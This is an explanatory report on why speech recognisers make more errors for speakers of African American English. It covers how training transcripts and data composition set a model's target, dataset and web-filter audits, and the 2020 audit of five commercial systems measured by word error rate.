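# Whose speech counts when training data define what a model should do

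## How speech recognisers learn, and what a dialect is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation programs, in-car controls and transcription services depend on it. ASR systems misrecognise some speakers more often than others. An error gap is the difference in error rate between two groups of speakers on comparable speech. In the United States, the best-documented gap is between speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans speak, and speakers of Mainstream US English, the prestige variety. A 2020 audit of five commercial systems found almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

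Nobody programmed that gap into the software. Developers train a modern recogniser to reproduce written transcripts of recordings, rather than writing rules about how English sounds. The choice of speakers and transcribers may therefore help determine whose speech the software transcribes accurately. Testing that idea requires knowing how the training works and what linguists mean by a dialect.

### Training on sound and text

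Speech recognisers usually learn through supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer. The example is a stretch of audio and the answer is a transcript. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, describe training as minimising a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output departs from the reference transcript, the text that counts as correct.

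Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, is a convenient example because its developers published the details. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, gathered 680,000 hours of audio from the internet for which a transcript already existed. They cut the audio into 30-second segments and converted each segment into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound carries in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new reading every hundredth of a second. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a series of numbers. A second part, the decoder, predicts the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each prediction draws on the sound and on the tokens that come earlier in the transcript. If X stands for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the transcript, the loss on one segment is

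L = −[log P(y₁ | X) + log P(y₂ | y₁, X) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)]

Suppose the transcript has "cold" at some point. The word adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The training program then works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. The largest Whisper model has about 1.5 billion such numbers. Radford and colleagues repeated the adjustment just over a million times, using 256 segments each time.

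This formula includes the speaker's words only as sound and leaves out what the speaker meant. The training target, meaning the behaviour that the procedure rewards, is to write what the transcriber wrote. As a result, early versions of Whisper guessed the names of the people speaking, and the guesses were plausible but almost always wrong. Many transcripts on the internet include the speaker's name, so training encouraged the model to guess one even though half a minute of sound is rarely enough to work it out. Radford and colleagues removed the habit with a short extra round of training on transcripts without names. They had also decided which text should count as correct before training, when they discarded transcripts that looked like the output of other recognition software, such as those entirely in capitals, so that Whisper would not pick up a machine's style.

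Some newer methods need far fewer transcripts but still depend on them. A system called wav2vec 2.0 first trains on speech with no text. The program hides stretches of the sound, and the network has to pick the right internal representation of each hidden stretch from a set that also contains wrong ones. According to Tabrej and colleagues, after training on 53,000 hours of speech this way, the system needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to get strong results on a standard test of people reading audiobooks. Training without text is not enough for the network to write anything, because it learns which letters go with which sounds from the transcripts.

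### From separate models to a single network

Older recognisers were assemblies of parts that engineers trained independently. The acoustic model scored how well a stretch of sound matched each speech sound of the language. A lexicon listed the pronunciation of every word. The language model, which engineers trained on text alone, scored how likely one sequence of words was compared with another. The system then looked for the words with the best combined score. Engineers still add a separate language model to some newer systems, and Tabrej and colleagues give the sum as

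log P(y) = log P_AM(y | X) + α log P_LM(y)

where y is a candidate text, AM and LM mark the acoustic and the language model, and α sets how much weight the language model gets.

A speaker may say "it's col' outside", without the final "d". If the lexicon lists "cold" only with its "d", the sound may fit "coal" better. The language model favours "cold", because people rarely write "it's coal outside". A dialect can therefore cause errors in more than one part of the older design: its sounds may be scarce in the acoustic training data, its pronunciations may be missing from the lexicon, and its word sequences may be scarce in the text used to train the language model. An engineer can at least add the missing pronunciations to the lexicon. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, did this for a related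 tool that lines up recordings with their transcripts. They added second pronunciations to a standard pronouncing dictionary, leaving out the last consonant of words such as "accent".

Whisper belongs to the newer, end-to-end type, in which one network maps audio straight to text and all its parts train together. It has no separate lexicon that engineers can inspect. Its decoder still does some language modelling, because it predicts each word partly from the words before it and so learns from the transcripts which words tend to follow which. Other end-to-end systems, such as wav2vec 2.0, predict the character at each instant without using the characters already predicted. These systems learn much less about word order, so engineers often add a separate language model. A single network is simpler to build and often more accurate, but when it gets a word wrong, it is harder to tell whether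 the error came from how it processed the sound or from which words it had learned to predict.

To build a chat model that takes audio directly, developers join an audio encoder to a large language model, the kind of system behind a text chatbot. The encoded sound goes into the model much as typed words would, so a person can ask a question aloud and get an answer without a transcript in between. The training examples include answers and other kinds of text as well as transcripts. If the model gets a spoken request wrong, the person may have no written version of it to check. These models can also serve as ordinary speech recognisers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts from 16 systems, including Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen.

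### Dialects as systems of rules

To linguists, a dialect is any systematic variety of a language with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, while an accent is pronunciation alone. The standard variety is therefore a dialect too, although in everyday use the word often suggests substandard language. Mainstream US English owes its position to schools, publishers and broadcasters, and its grammar is no more regular than that of other dialects.

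In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, recognised AAE as the primary language of its African American students and proposed to use it in teaching them standard English. Much of the press and the public responded with ridicule. A few weeks later, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The resolution added that the distinction between a language and a dialect is mostly social and political. Swedish and Norwegian, for example, are considered separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while varieties of Chinese are popularly considered dialects of one language even when their speakers cannot understand each other.

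The evidence that AAE follows rules lies largely in what its speakers do not say. Two features show that they leave out sounds and words only in certain places. If AAE were Mainstream US English spoken carelessly, sounds and words would go missing more or less anywhere.

Consonant cluster reduction is the dropping of a word's final consonant when it follows another consonant, as when "cold" is said "col'". In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, John Rickford (1997), the linguist who drafted the resolution, used the word "pant" to answer the charge of laziness. He explained that speakers of AAE may say "tes'" for "test" and "han'" for "hand", but they keep the "t" of "pant". The second consonant can drop only if the vocal cords vibrate for both consonants, as in "nd", or for neither, as in "st". In "nt" they vibrate only for the first. Reduction is more common before a consonant than before a vowel,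 and more common in a word like "wind" than in "guessed", where the last sound marks the past tense. Speakers of other varieties also reduce clusters, at different rates.

Real recordings are harder to classify than these rules suggest. Mojarad and Tang had two annotators judge 2,714 words with such clusters. The annotators agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether the consonant was missing, not far above chance. Mojarad and Tang suspect that the reduction is a matter of degree, and that a faint "d" falls somewhere between present and absent. Their dictionary also allowed for a reduced pronunciation of "accent", which Rickford's rule would exclude.

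The second feature is the null copula, the regular omission of "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". The classic work, Labov's (1969) *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, studied six groups of boys and teenagers in Harlem and 20 working-class adults from the same area. Labov preferred recordings of ordinary talk to questions about grammar, because people who live alongside a more prestigious dialect tend to answer such questions by its standards. He found that AAE can leave out "is" and "are" wherever standard English can shorten them to "'s" and "'re", and nowhere else. For example, standard English can't shorten the last "is" in "He's as nice as he says he is", and AAE can't leave it out.

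Labov argued that AAE has a present-tense "be" that speakers can omit, while some observers had proposed the simpler account that it has none, like Hungarian and Hebrew in such sentences. His speakers said "That's what he is" and "You got to be good", kept "was" and "were", and said "I'm" in well over 99 percent of cases. A speaker who lacked the verb could not produce it in just those places. The omission is also optional, since everyone in the study sometimes kept "is" or "are" where the rule would have allowed them to drop it.

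Not all African Americans speak AAE, and Rickford doubts that anyone uses all of its features all the time. These features are more common among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among teenagers than middle-aged people, and in casual speech than in formal speech. Comparing Black and white speakers is therefore only a rough way to compare two dialects. Knowing English also doesn't guarantee understanding AAE. Rickford gave 25 white and 25 African American people the sentence "She bin married", which, with stress on "bin", means that she got married long ago and is still married. When he asked whether the woman was still married, 23 of the African Americans and 8 of the white participants said yes.

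### Names, and a corpus

The variety has had many names. The psychologist Robert Williams coined "Ebonics" in 1973, according to the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers. Linguists have since used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language (AAL) and African American English (AAE). For example, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) use AAL in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, while Mojarad and Tang use AAE. The prestige variety is called Standard American English (SAE), Mainstream American English (MAE), White Mainstream English (WME) or, by Metzger and colleagues, Mainstream US English (MUSE). From here on, this report uses AAE and Mainstream US English, whatever terms a source uses.

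Most American studies of the error gap draw on one collection, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Kendall and Farrington (2023), in *The Corpus of Regional African American Language*, present it as the first public corpus of its kind. It contains about 160 hours of transcribed recordings from more than 220 interviews, recorded between 1966 and 2019 with people born between 1888 and 2005. The interviews took place in cities such as Washington and Detroit and in smaller places such as Princeville, North Carolina.

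Transcribers followed a set of rules to turn those hours into text. According to the *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018), undergraduate assistants typed the first version, a graduate student in linguistics corrected it against the audio, and a third pass marked private details for removal and fixed inconsistencies. The transcribers wrote differences of grammar as they heard them, but put differences of pronunciation into standard spelling, apart from a fixed list of forms such as "gonna" and "finna". They therefore wrote "He a pastor" without adding "is", but wrote "col'" as "cold". Sometimes a missing sound could be either kind of difference. In "the boy name Bill", the speaker may have reduced the consonant cluster at the end of "named" or may have used the verb without a past ending. The instruction for such cases is to write "named".

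Other transcribers could reasonably follow other rules. A captioning firm might tell its staff to write "he's a pastor" for readers who expect the verb. Given the same recording, a recogniser that left out the "is" would be right by the first set of transcripts and wrong by the second. If the transcripts define correct behaviour, whoever sets the transcription rules decides what counts as correct.

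## How training data set the target, and who is in the data

Transcribers can settle the correct text only for recordings that somebody has collected. If few speakers in the collection use AAE, a recogniser gets little practice on AAE, however careful the transcribers are. An argument in five premises leads from there to a conclusion about whom AI systems serve:

1. A trained model's target is whatever minimises the loss over its training data.
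2. Those data contain much more of some dialects than of others.
3. Unequal representation causes unequal error.
4. A speaker whom the software misrecognises does not get what they asked for.
5. Preference tuning, the further training of a model on judgements of which of two outputs is better, draws on data with the same imbalance and inherits it.

If all five hold, the share of each kind of speaker, text or rater in a training set (its data composition) determines whose intentions a system serves.

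Training aims at the lowest loss almost by definition, although developers choose the loss function as well as the data, and a real network only gets near the minimum. Outsiders can count how much of each dialect the data contain if they can see the data. It is harder to show that unequal representation causes unequal error, because recognisers may handle a scarce dialect badly for some other reason, such as poor recordings. Whether an error prevents people from getting what they asked for depends on the task. Preference tuning adds raters, who are different people from the speakers in a speech corpus. "Decides" is also a strong word, since it requires data composition to outweigh the design of the network and the loss function.

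### The loss as a sum over groups

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so each group counts in proportion to the number of examples it supplies. For two groups, A and B, the average is

L = α_A L_A + α_B L_B

where L_A and L_B are the average losses on each group's own examples, and α_A and α_B are the groups' shares of the data, which add up to 1. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write a model's expected error over a whole population in the same way, with each group's share of the population as its weight. The two sets of weights can be far apart. A group might make up 5 percent of a product's users and half a percent of its training data, and only the half percent enters the training loss. Developers can change the weights, for instance by training on the worst-served group, but the plain average is the usual choice.

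If group B supplies 5 percent of the training examples and group A supplies the rest, a change to the network that lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of A's examples and raises it by 1 on each of B's still lowers the total loss. A change that helps B without affecting A also lowers the total, however small B's share is. A small share therefore harms B mainly when the two groups need different outputs for the same input, or when B's examples are too few to learn from.

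In an invented example, two groups of speakers need different outputs for the same sound. Speakers in both groups sometimes say "col'" in sentences where either "cold" or "coal" would make sense. When speakers in group A say it, they mean "cold" only 1 percent of the time, because they nearly always pronounce the "d" in that word. Speakers in group B often drop the "d", and they mean "cold" 80 percent of the time. Group B supplies 5 percent of the occurrences of the sound, and the transcripts always give the word the speaker meant.

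A network that cannot tell the groups apart has to give "cold" a single probability for everybody. The loss is lowest when that probability equals the frequency of "cold" in the pooled data:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0495

"Coal" is much more likely, so the recogniser always writes "coal". It is wrong 1 percent of the time for A, 80 percent for B and 4.95 percent overall. A developer who checks only the overall figure will think the system works well.

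Raising B's share does not help B until the pooled frequency of "cold" passes one half. If b is B's share, that happens when 0.01(1 − b) + 0.80b = 0.5, or b ≈ 0.62, so equal shares are not enough. Above 62 percent, the recogniser writes "cold" for everybody, and A's speakers get the wrong word almost every time.

If the network can infer the dialect from the rest of the utterance, for example from the vowels or a missing "is", it can write "coal" for A and "cold" for B. B's error then falls to 20 percent with no change in the shares.

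| What the network can do | B's share | Error for A | Error for B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the groups apart | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.95% |
| Cannot tell the groups apart | 50% | 1% | 80% | 40.5% |
| Cannot tell the groups apart | 65% | 99% | 20% | 47.65% |
| Infers the dialect | 5% | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |

Training strongly rewards a network for picking up clues to the dialect, because using them lowers the average loss from 0.197 to 0.078. A network that doesn't use them gives a probability of only 0.0495 to the word that B's speakers usually mean, so B's 5 percent of the occurrences produce about 61 percent of the loss. If a real recogniser still writes "coal" for everybody, the clues may be faint, or B's speakers may be too few for the network to have learned what the clues mean.

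### Outvoted, or too rare to learn from

A model can serve a small group, B, badly for two separate reasons. The first is that one rule has to serve everybody, and the examples from a larger group, A, determine that rule. More data in the same proportions will not help B's speakers, since a million occurrences lead to the same choice as a thousand. The second is that B's speech is too rare to learn from. In that case A's examples do no harm, and the result depends on how many examples B has, whatever its share of the data.

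Suppose a simple learner knows which group each speaker belongs to and picks the word it has seen more often from that group. If it has seen one example from B, there is a 20 percent chance that the example is "coal", and B's average error is 32 percent. With three examples the average error is about 26 percent, and with a few dozen it is practically 20 percent. A training set ten times as large, with the same shares, would fix this problem but would not help outvoted speakers.

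*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes a similar statistical distinction, dividing the difference in error between two groups into bias, variance and noise. Bias here means error that arises because the chosen kind of model is not flexible enough to fit both groups. Variance can differ because one group has fewer examples. Noise is the error that remains for the best possible model. For B, 20 points of the 80 percent error are noise, because B's speakers sometimes mean "coal", and the other 60 come from having one rule for everybody. A's noise is only 1 percent. The paper proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it has more information or does worse than the best possible model for some group. So even perfect knowledge of the dialect would leave a gap of 19 points on this sound. To narrow it, the recogniser would need more information,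 such as a longer stretch of conversation.

Rolf and colleagues offer a formula for how a group's error falls as data accumulate:

error for group g ≈ σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ, which can differ between groups, and the exponents p and q are estimates from experiments. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is the error that examples from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. The formula describes rarity well, but it can't represent outvoting, because in it extra examples from A can only reduce the error for B.

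The formula also implies that a small group should have more than its proportional share, even if the developer cares only about the overall error, because the thousandth example from B improves the model more than the hundred-thousandth from A. If p is 1 and the constants are the same for both groups, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population should supply about 19 percent of the examples. In their experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that giving extra weight to a scarce group's examples sometimes helped, but that the composition of the dataset influenced performance most consistently.

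Later experiments give less support to the premise that unequal representation causes unequal error. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that classify chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits, each on 11 versions of its data. The versions were the same size, but the share of a given group rose in steps from zero to 100 percent. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this training included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if the training had left them out. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor initial performance on it consistently predicted how much the group would gain.

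Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of the groups' shares of the training data depends on how far apart the model's internal representations place examples from different groups that have the same right answer. If the X-rays of an old and a young patient with the same diagnosis look alike inside the model, a rule learned from one works for the other, and the shares hardly matter. They proved this for the simple case in which training changes only the network's last layer, and their evidence that separation causes the sensitivity to shares is preliminary. By this measure, the groups in the "col'" example are well apart, since A's speakers pronounce the "d" of "cold" and B's often drop it. But AAE and Mainstream US English have most of their words and sounds in common, so the share of AAE speakers in a training set could matter a great deal for "cold" and very little for "table".

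Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a speech recogniser performed unequally across dialects even though its training data were balanced between them.

A network may also fail to use what it can infer about a speaker's dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models the same reasoning problems in AAE and in Mainstream US English. A simple classifier could tell the two dialects apart at least 99 percent of the time from a model's internal numbers at the point of answering, but models from the same families still reasoned less accurately on the AAE versions. Yang also found that the adjustments each text would cause in training differed more between two versions of one problem than between two unrelated documents in Mainstream US English, which suggests that practice on mainstream text carries over poorly to AAE. These models read text, so the result does not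 transfer directly to sound, but it gives some reason to doubt that clues to the dialect will be enough to bring B's error down to 20 percent.

### Who speaks in the speech datasets

Linguists can check transcripts for AAE by counting its grammatical features. One is habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30", which means that the speaker is usually there by then. *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) compared CORAAL with four collections that developers commonly use to train or test recognisers. Switchboard and Fisher consist of telephone conversations, TIMIT of sentences read aloud and LibriSpeech of audiobooks. Habitual "be" was far less frequent in all four than in CORAAL, and it appeared in far fewer of the transcripts and beside a narrower range of words. The range matters because many recognisers predict each word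 partly from its neighbours. Joshua Martin's 2022 doctoral thesis, which Mojarad and Tang summarise, found that "ain't" and the "done" in "he done left" are also infrequent in these collections.

Santiago, Martin and colleagues (2022) attribute many of the errors that language software makes with AAE to this kind of rarity, and note that habitual "be" has the same form as every other "be". Both of B's problems can therefore arise at once. A network has few examples of "they be late" to learn from, and the many examples of "they'll be late" make it more likely to add a "will" that the speaker didn't say.

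Such counts miss any AAE that transcribers changed into standard English. They also don't show that rarity causes errors, because nobody in these studies retrained a recogniser with more of the missing grammar.

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit, found that most datasets do not record who is speaking. It identified 175 audio datasets in research papers from May 2023 to May 2024 and examined nine of the largest or most popular in detail, including some of music. None of these nine datasets documents race or ethnicity, and only two document accent: LibriVox, a library of audiobooks recorded by volunteers, and VCTK, in which people read sentences from a Scottish newspaper. Of 77 speech datasets, 50 contain only English.

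LibriVox or datasets derived from it, such as LibriSpeech, appeared in 35 of the 59 speech papers that Agnew and colleagues reviewed. LibriVox books are out of copyright, and many are more than a century old. A volunteer who speaks AAE reads them in their own accent but with the author's grammar. Recruiting more Black readers would therefore add examples of AAE pronunciations such as "col'", but hardly any of AAE grammar such as "he a pastor".

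Mozilla's Common Voice, for which volunteers read short sentences aloud, has the same limitation. Audits of two of its versions, cited by Metzger and colleagues, found that Mainstream US English was by far the most common accent in its English recordings. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, includes English in 15 European accents, but this makes up only 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours. Developers also test their systems on collections like these, so they can miss the errors this skew causes.

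*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets from 1990 to 2024 and found no improvement in the representation of languages and regions over the last decade of that period. Its categories are languages and countries, so a dataset could do well on both while containing a single dialect of English.

### Web text and its filters

Text matters too, because many speech recognisers use language models. The first stage of training a large language model, called pretraining, uses enormous amounts of text from the web.

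*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) estimated the amount of AAE in 12 open pretraining collections, using a classifier that other researchers had built from Twitter posts. AAE made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in every collection except FineWeb-Edu. That collection, which keeps only educational text and served as the baseline, had 0.0009 percent. The training loss is calculated over tokens rather than documents, and AAE documents in one sample were about a third shorter than mainstream ones, so AAE's effective share may be even smaller.

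The classifier makes many mistakes. Three annotators, all native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics, read texts it had flagged in C4, one of the most widely used collections. They found features of AAE in only 23 to 45 percent of these texts, depending on the classifier's score, and the percentage was lowest for the highest scores. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The annotators' findings suggest that the true share of AAE is lower than the estimate, although they did not look for AAE that the classifier had missed. It is also unclear what a fair share would be. Deas and colleagues compare the figures with the American population, but the English-language web is international, and many people who speak AAE write Mainstream US English online.

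The annotators judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they saw features of AAE were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the documents that the classifier flagged in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Training on this material exposes a model to some AAE, but not much of the way people would talk to a voice assistant.

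Before training, developers filter web text to remove spam, pornography and anything else they consider poor. C4's filter includes a block list, which removes any page containing a listed word. Deas and colleagues counted documents with and without the list and found that it removes about 8 percent of all documents and about 37 percent of those the classifier labels as AAE. It also changes which features of the dialect are most common. The null copula was the most frequent feature before the list was applied and far less prominent afterward.

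Newer filters are usually models that score a text for quality, toxicity or language. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of AAE and mainstream texts from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of web pages, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAE texts. But the comparison relied on texts the classifier scored at 0.8 or higher, and in C4 the annotators found AAE in less than a third of such texts, so a filter may have been right to reject many of them as junk. In a second comparison, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep genuine speech from CORAAL than lyrics or tweets. Hardly any such transcripts exist online, however, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters do.

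Developers who filter training data for quality often define quality by example. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to separate books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. It then favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban places scored higher.

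These effects were modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where the proportion of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or where home values were twice as high. Together, the characteristics explained about 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger influence. An opinion piece about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would count against most conversation. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it did not favour accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, and school newspapers are mostly in standard English. Their evidence is about how defining quality by example can favour some writers over others, even if nobody intends it.

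### Data that outsiders cannot see

All these counts come from collections that researchers could inspect. The companies that make the best-known systems do not publish their training sets. Agnew and colleagues found 77 proprietary datasets in the papers they reviewed, 61 of them unreleased. OpenAI has not disclosed the sources of the audio used to train the original Whisper. Deas and colleagues could not examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3, though some of the open collections they studied are attempts to reproduce commercial ones.

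Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company paid for thousands of hours of African American English or used filters stricter than any that researchers have tested. A company may also train on recordings of its own customers, in which case people who gave up on the product after too many errors would be missing from the next training set. The claim that training data favour some dialects is therefore well supported for open collections but only a reasonable guess for commercial ones. Outsiders cannot check whether a system's errors track each dialect's share of the data without knowing those shares, but they can play recordings of different speakers to the finished system and count the mistakes.

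## Word error rate and the measured gap between speakers

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which compares the output with the reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference is "we had a cold day in the spring" and the output is "we had a coal day in spring", the output has one substitution, "coal" for "cold", and one deletion, "the". The reference has eight words, so the WER is 2/8, or 0.25. Both errors count the same, although "coal" changes the meaning of the sentence and few readers would notice that "the" is missing.

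A scoring program lines up the two texts in the way that requires the fewest changes. Because insertions count, the WER can be higher than 1. If a recogniser turns "call Dad" into five other words, it makes two substitutions and three insertions, for a WER of 2.5.

The average WER over many recordings depends on how researchers calculate it. A system might make 3 errors in a 5-word recording and 5 errors in a 45-word one. Its WER is 0.16 if researchers pool all the words, and about 0.36 if they average the two recordings' rates. Published figures use both methods.

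### The audit of 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies have since replaced those systems, but tests of newer ones still find gaps between speakers.

The Black speakers came from CORAAL interviews in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, D.C.; and Rochester, New York. The white speakers came from interviews in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County in a similar collection, Voices of California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks, and put the human and machine transcripts into a common format. This produced 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers.

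Age and gender also affect how well recognisers work, so a difference in either could look like a difference between races. Koenecke and colleagues controlled for both with propensity-score matching. They estimated the probability that a snippet came from a Black speaker, given only the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They then paired snippets from the two groups with almost the same probability and excluded the rest. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, totalling 19.8 hours, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The groups still differed in region and, to some extent, in recording equipment.

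| Comparison | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean WER, all five systems | 0.35 | 0.19 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Mean WER, Microsoft (most accurate) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Mean WER, Apple (least accurate) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 22 | 2.0 |
| Mean WER, men | 0.41 | 0.21 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Mean WER, women | 0.30 | 0.17 | 13 | 1.8 |
| Snippets with a WER above 0.5 | 23% | 1.6% | 21 | 14 |

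For the last row, Koenecke and colleagues averaged each snippet's WER over the five systems and assumed that a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is useless. The gender comparison is less reliable than the racial one because the matching did not make the men and women within each group alike. In a separate regression that adjusted for age and snippet length, the gender gap was also larger among Black speakers than among white speakers.

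The median WER also varied by location. It was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington, but only 0.20 in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 0.18 and Humboldt's 0.15. Race alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, since the speakers in both Rochester and Washington were Black.

To find out whether the Rochester speakers used less AAE, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites and worked out a dialect density measure, the number of AAE features divided by the number of words. One speaker from Princeville said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted five features in these 13 words:

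- "at" without its final consonant
- "that" with a "d"-like sound at the start
- "Enterprise" with its first "r" turned into a vowel
- "name" without the plural "s"
- "done" to mark a completed action

The density is 5/13, or 0.38, which is high. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the error rates followed the same ranking. Men had a higher average density than women, 0.13 against 0.096, and higher error rates. Across the 150 snippets, the WER tended to rise with the density. This pattern is better evidence about dialect than the comparison between races, because all the speakers are Black.

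The measure is still crude. An average snippet of 47 words contained 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical features, so the density mostly reflects pronunciation. Two other linguists each rescored 10 of the snippets, and their scores correlated with the originals at 0.92 and 0.74. Only 13 speakers came from Rochester, and Koenecke and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether these speakers' low density is typical of the city.

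### Testing vocabulary, grammar and sound

Koenecke and colleagues tested vocabulary, grammar and sound separately, without access to the inside of any system.

The researchers first checked whether vocabulary explained the gap, since a system cannot write a word that is missing from its list of possible words. The companies did not publish their lists, so the researchers collected every word that each system had written at least once. For Google this gave 8,852 words, which covered 98.7 percent of what the Black speakers said and 98.6 percent of what the white speakers said. The other systems' figures were also 98 to 99 percent for both groups, so missing words could explain very little of the gap.

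For grammar they used perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of words x₁ to x_N it is

perplexity = exp(−[log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / (N − 1))

If a model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. The companies' language models were not available either, so the researchers used three public ones. The Black speakers' words had lower perplexity under all three. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

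The result surprised the researchers, because the same models gave much lower perplexity to standard grammar. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and "where they from" had 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from". Koenecke and colleagues suggest that average perplexity was still lower for the Black speakers partly because they used fewer different words, 5,651 against 6,280, and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. Grammatical features of AAE were also rare in the snippets. An average over whole snippets is therefore a poor measure of how well a language model predicts a null copula when one occurs.

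The last test compared 206 pairs of identical phrases, each pair spoken by a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. The phrases were five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the".

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 16 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 11 | 2.1 |
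| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 | 1.9 |

Since the words were identical, the cause had to be in the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap arises mainly in the acoustic models, which match audio to speech sounds. They had not seen the training data, but inferred that the models were probably trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

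Koenecke et al. (2020) describe the gap on identical phrases as equally large. That is true of the ratio between error rates, which averages about 2, but the difference shrinks from 16 percentage points on the full snippets to about 10. This does not prove that grammar accounts for the other 6 points, because the phrases are short and ordinary and the systems did better on them for everybody. But the test could hardly have detected an effect of grammar, since a phrase qualified only if a white speaker had also said it, which rules out most sentences like "he a pastor". The test shows that sound is enough to produce a large gap but does not establish how much grammar adds. Martin and Tang (2020), who studied errors around the habitual "be" of African American English, argued that fair systems must deal with dialect differences beyond the acoustic model.

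### Difference, ratio and worst-off group

The gap in the 2020 results can look moderate or very large, depending on how it is measured. The difference of 16 points means Black speakers get 16 more errors per hundred words, which is what matters to someone correcting a transcript. The ratio of 1.8 is more useful for comparing easy recordings with hard ones. Apple's gap was almost twice as large as Microsoft's when measured as a difference, but nearly the same when measured as a ratio. The ratio also changes if one compares accuracy instead of errors. If accuracy is 1 minus the WER, white speakers got 0.81 and Black speakers 0.65, a ratio of only 1.25.

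Counting useless transcripts gives a ratio of 14, because a moderate shift in the average can greatly increase the number of very bad results. This measure may be closest to a user's experience, since a transcript with half its words wrong is hardly worth correcting. But the ratio depends on the threshold, and nobody in the study asked users whether a word error rate of 0.5 was the right one. If the threshold were close to zero, nearly every snippet from both groups would fail and the ratio would be near 1.

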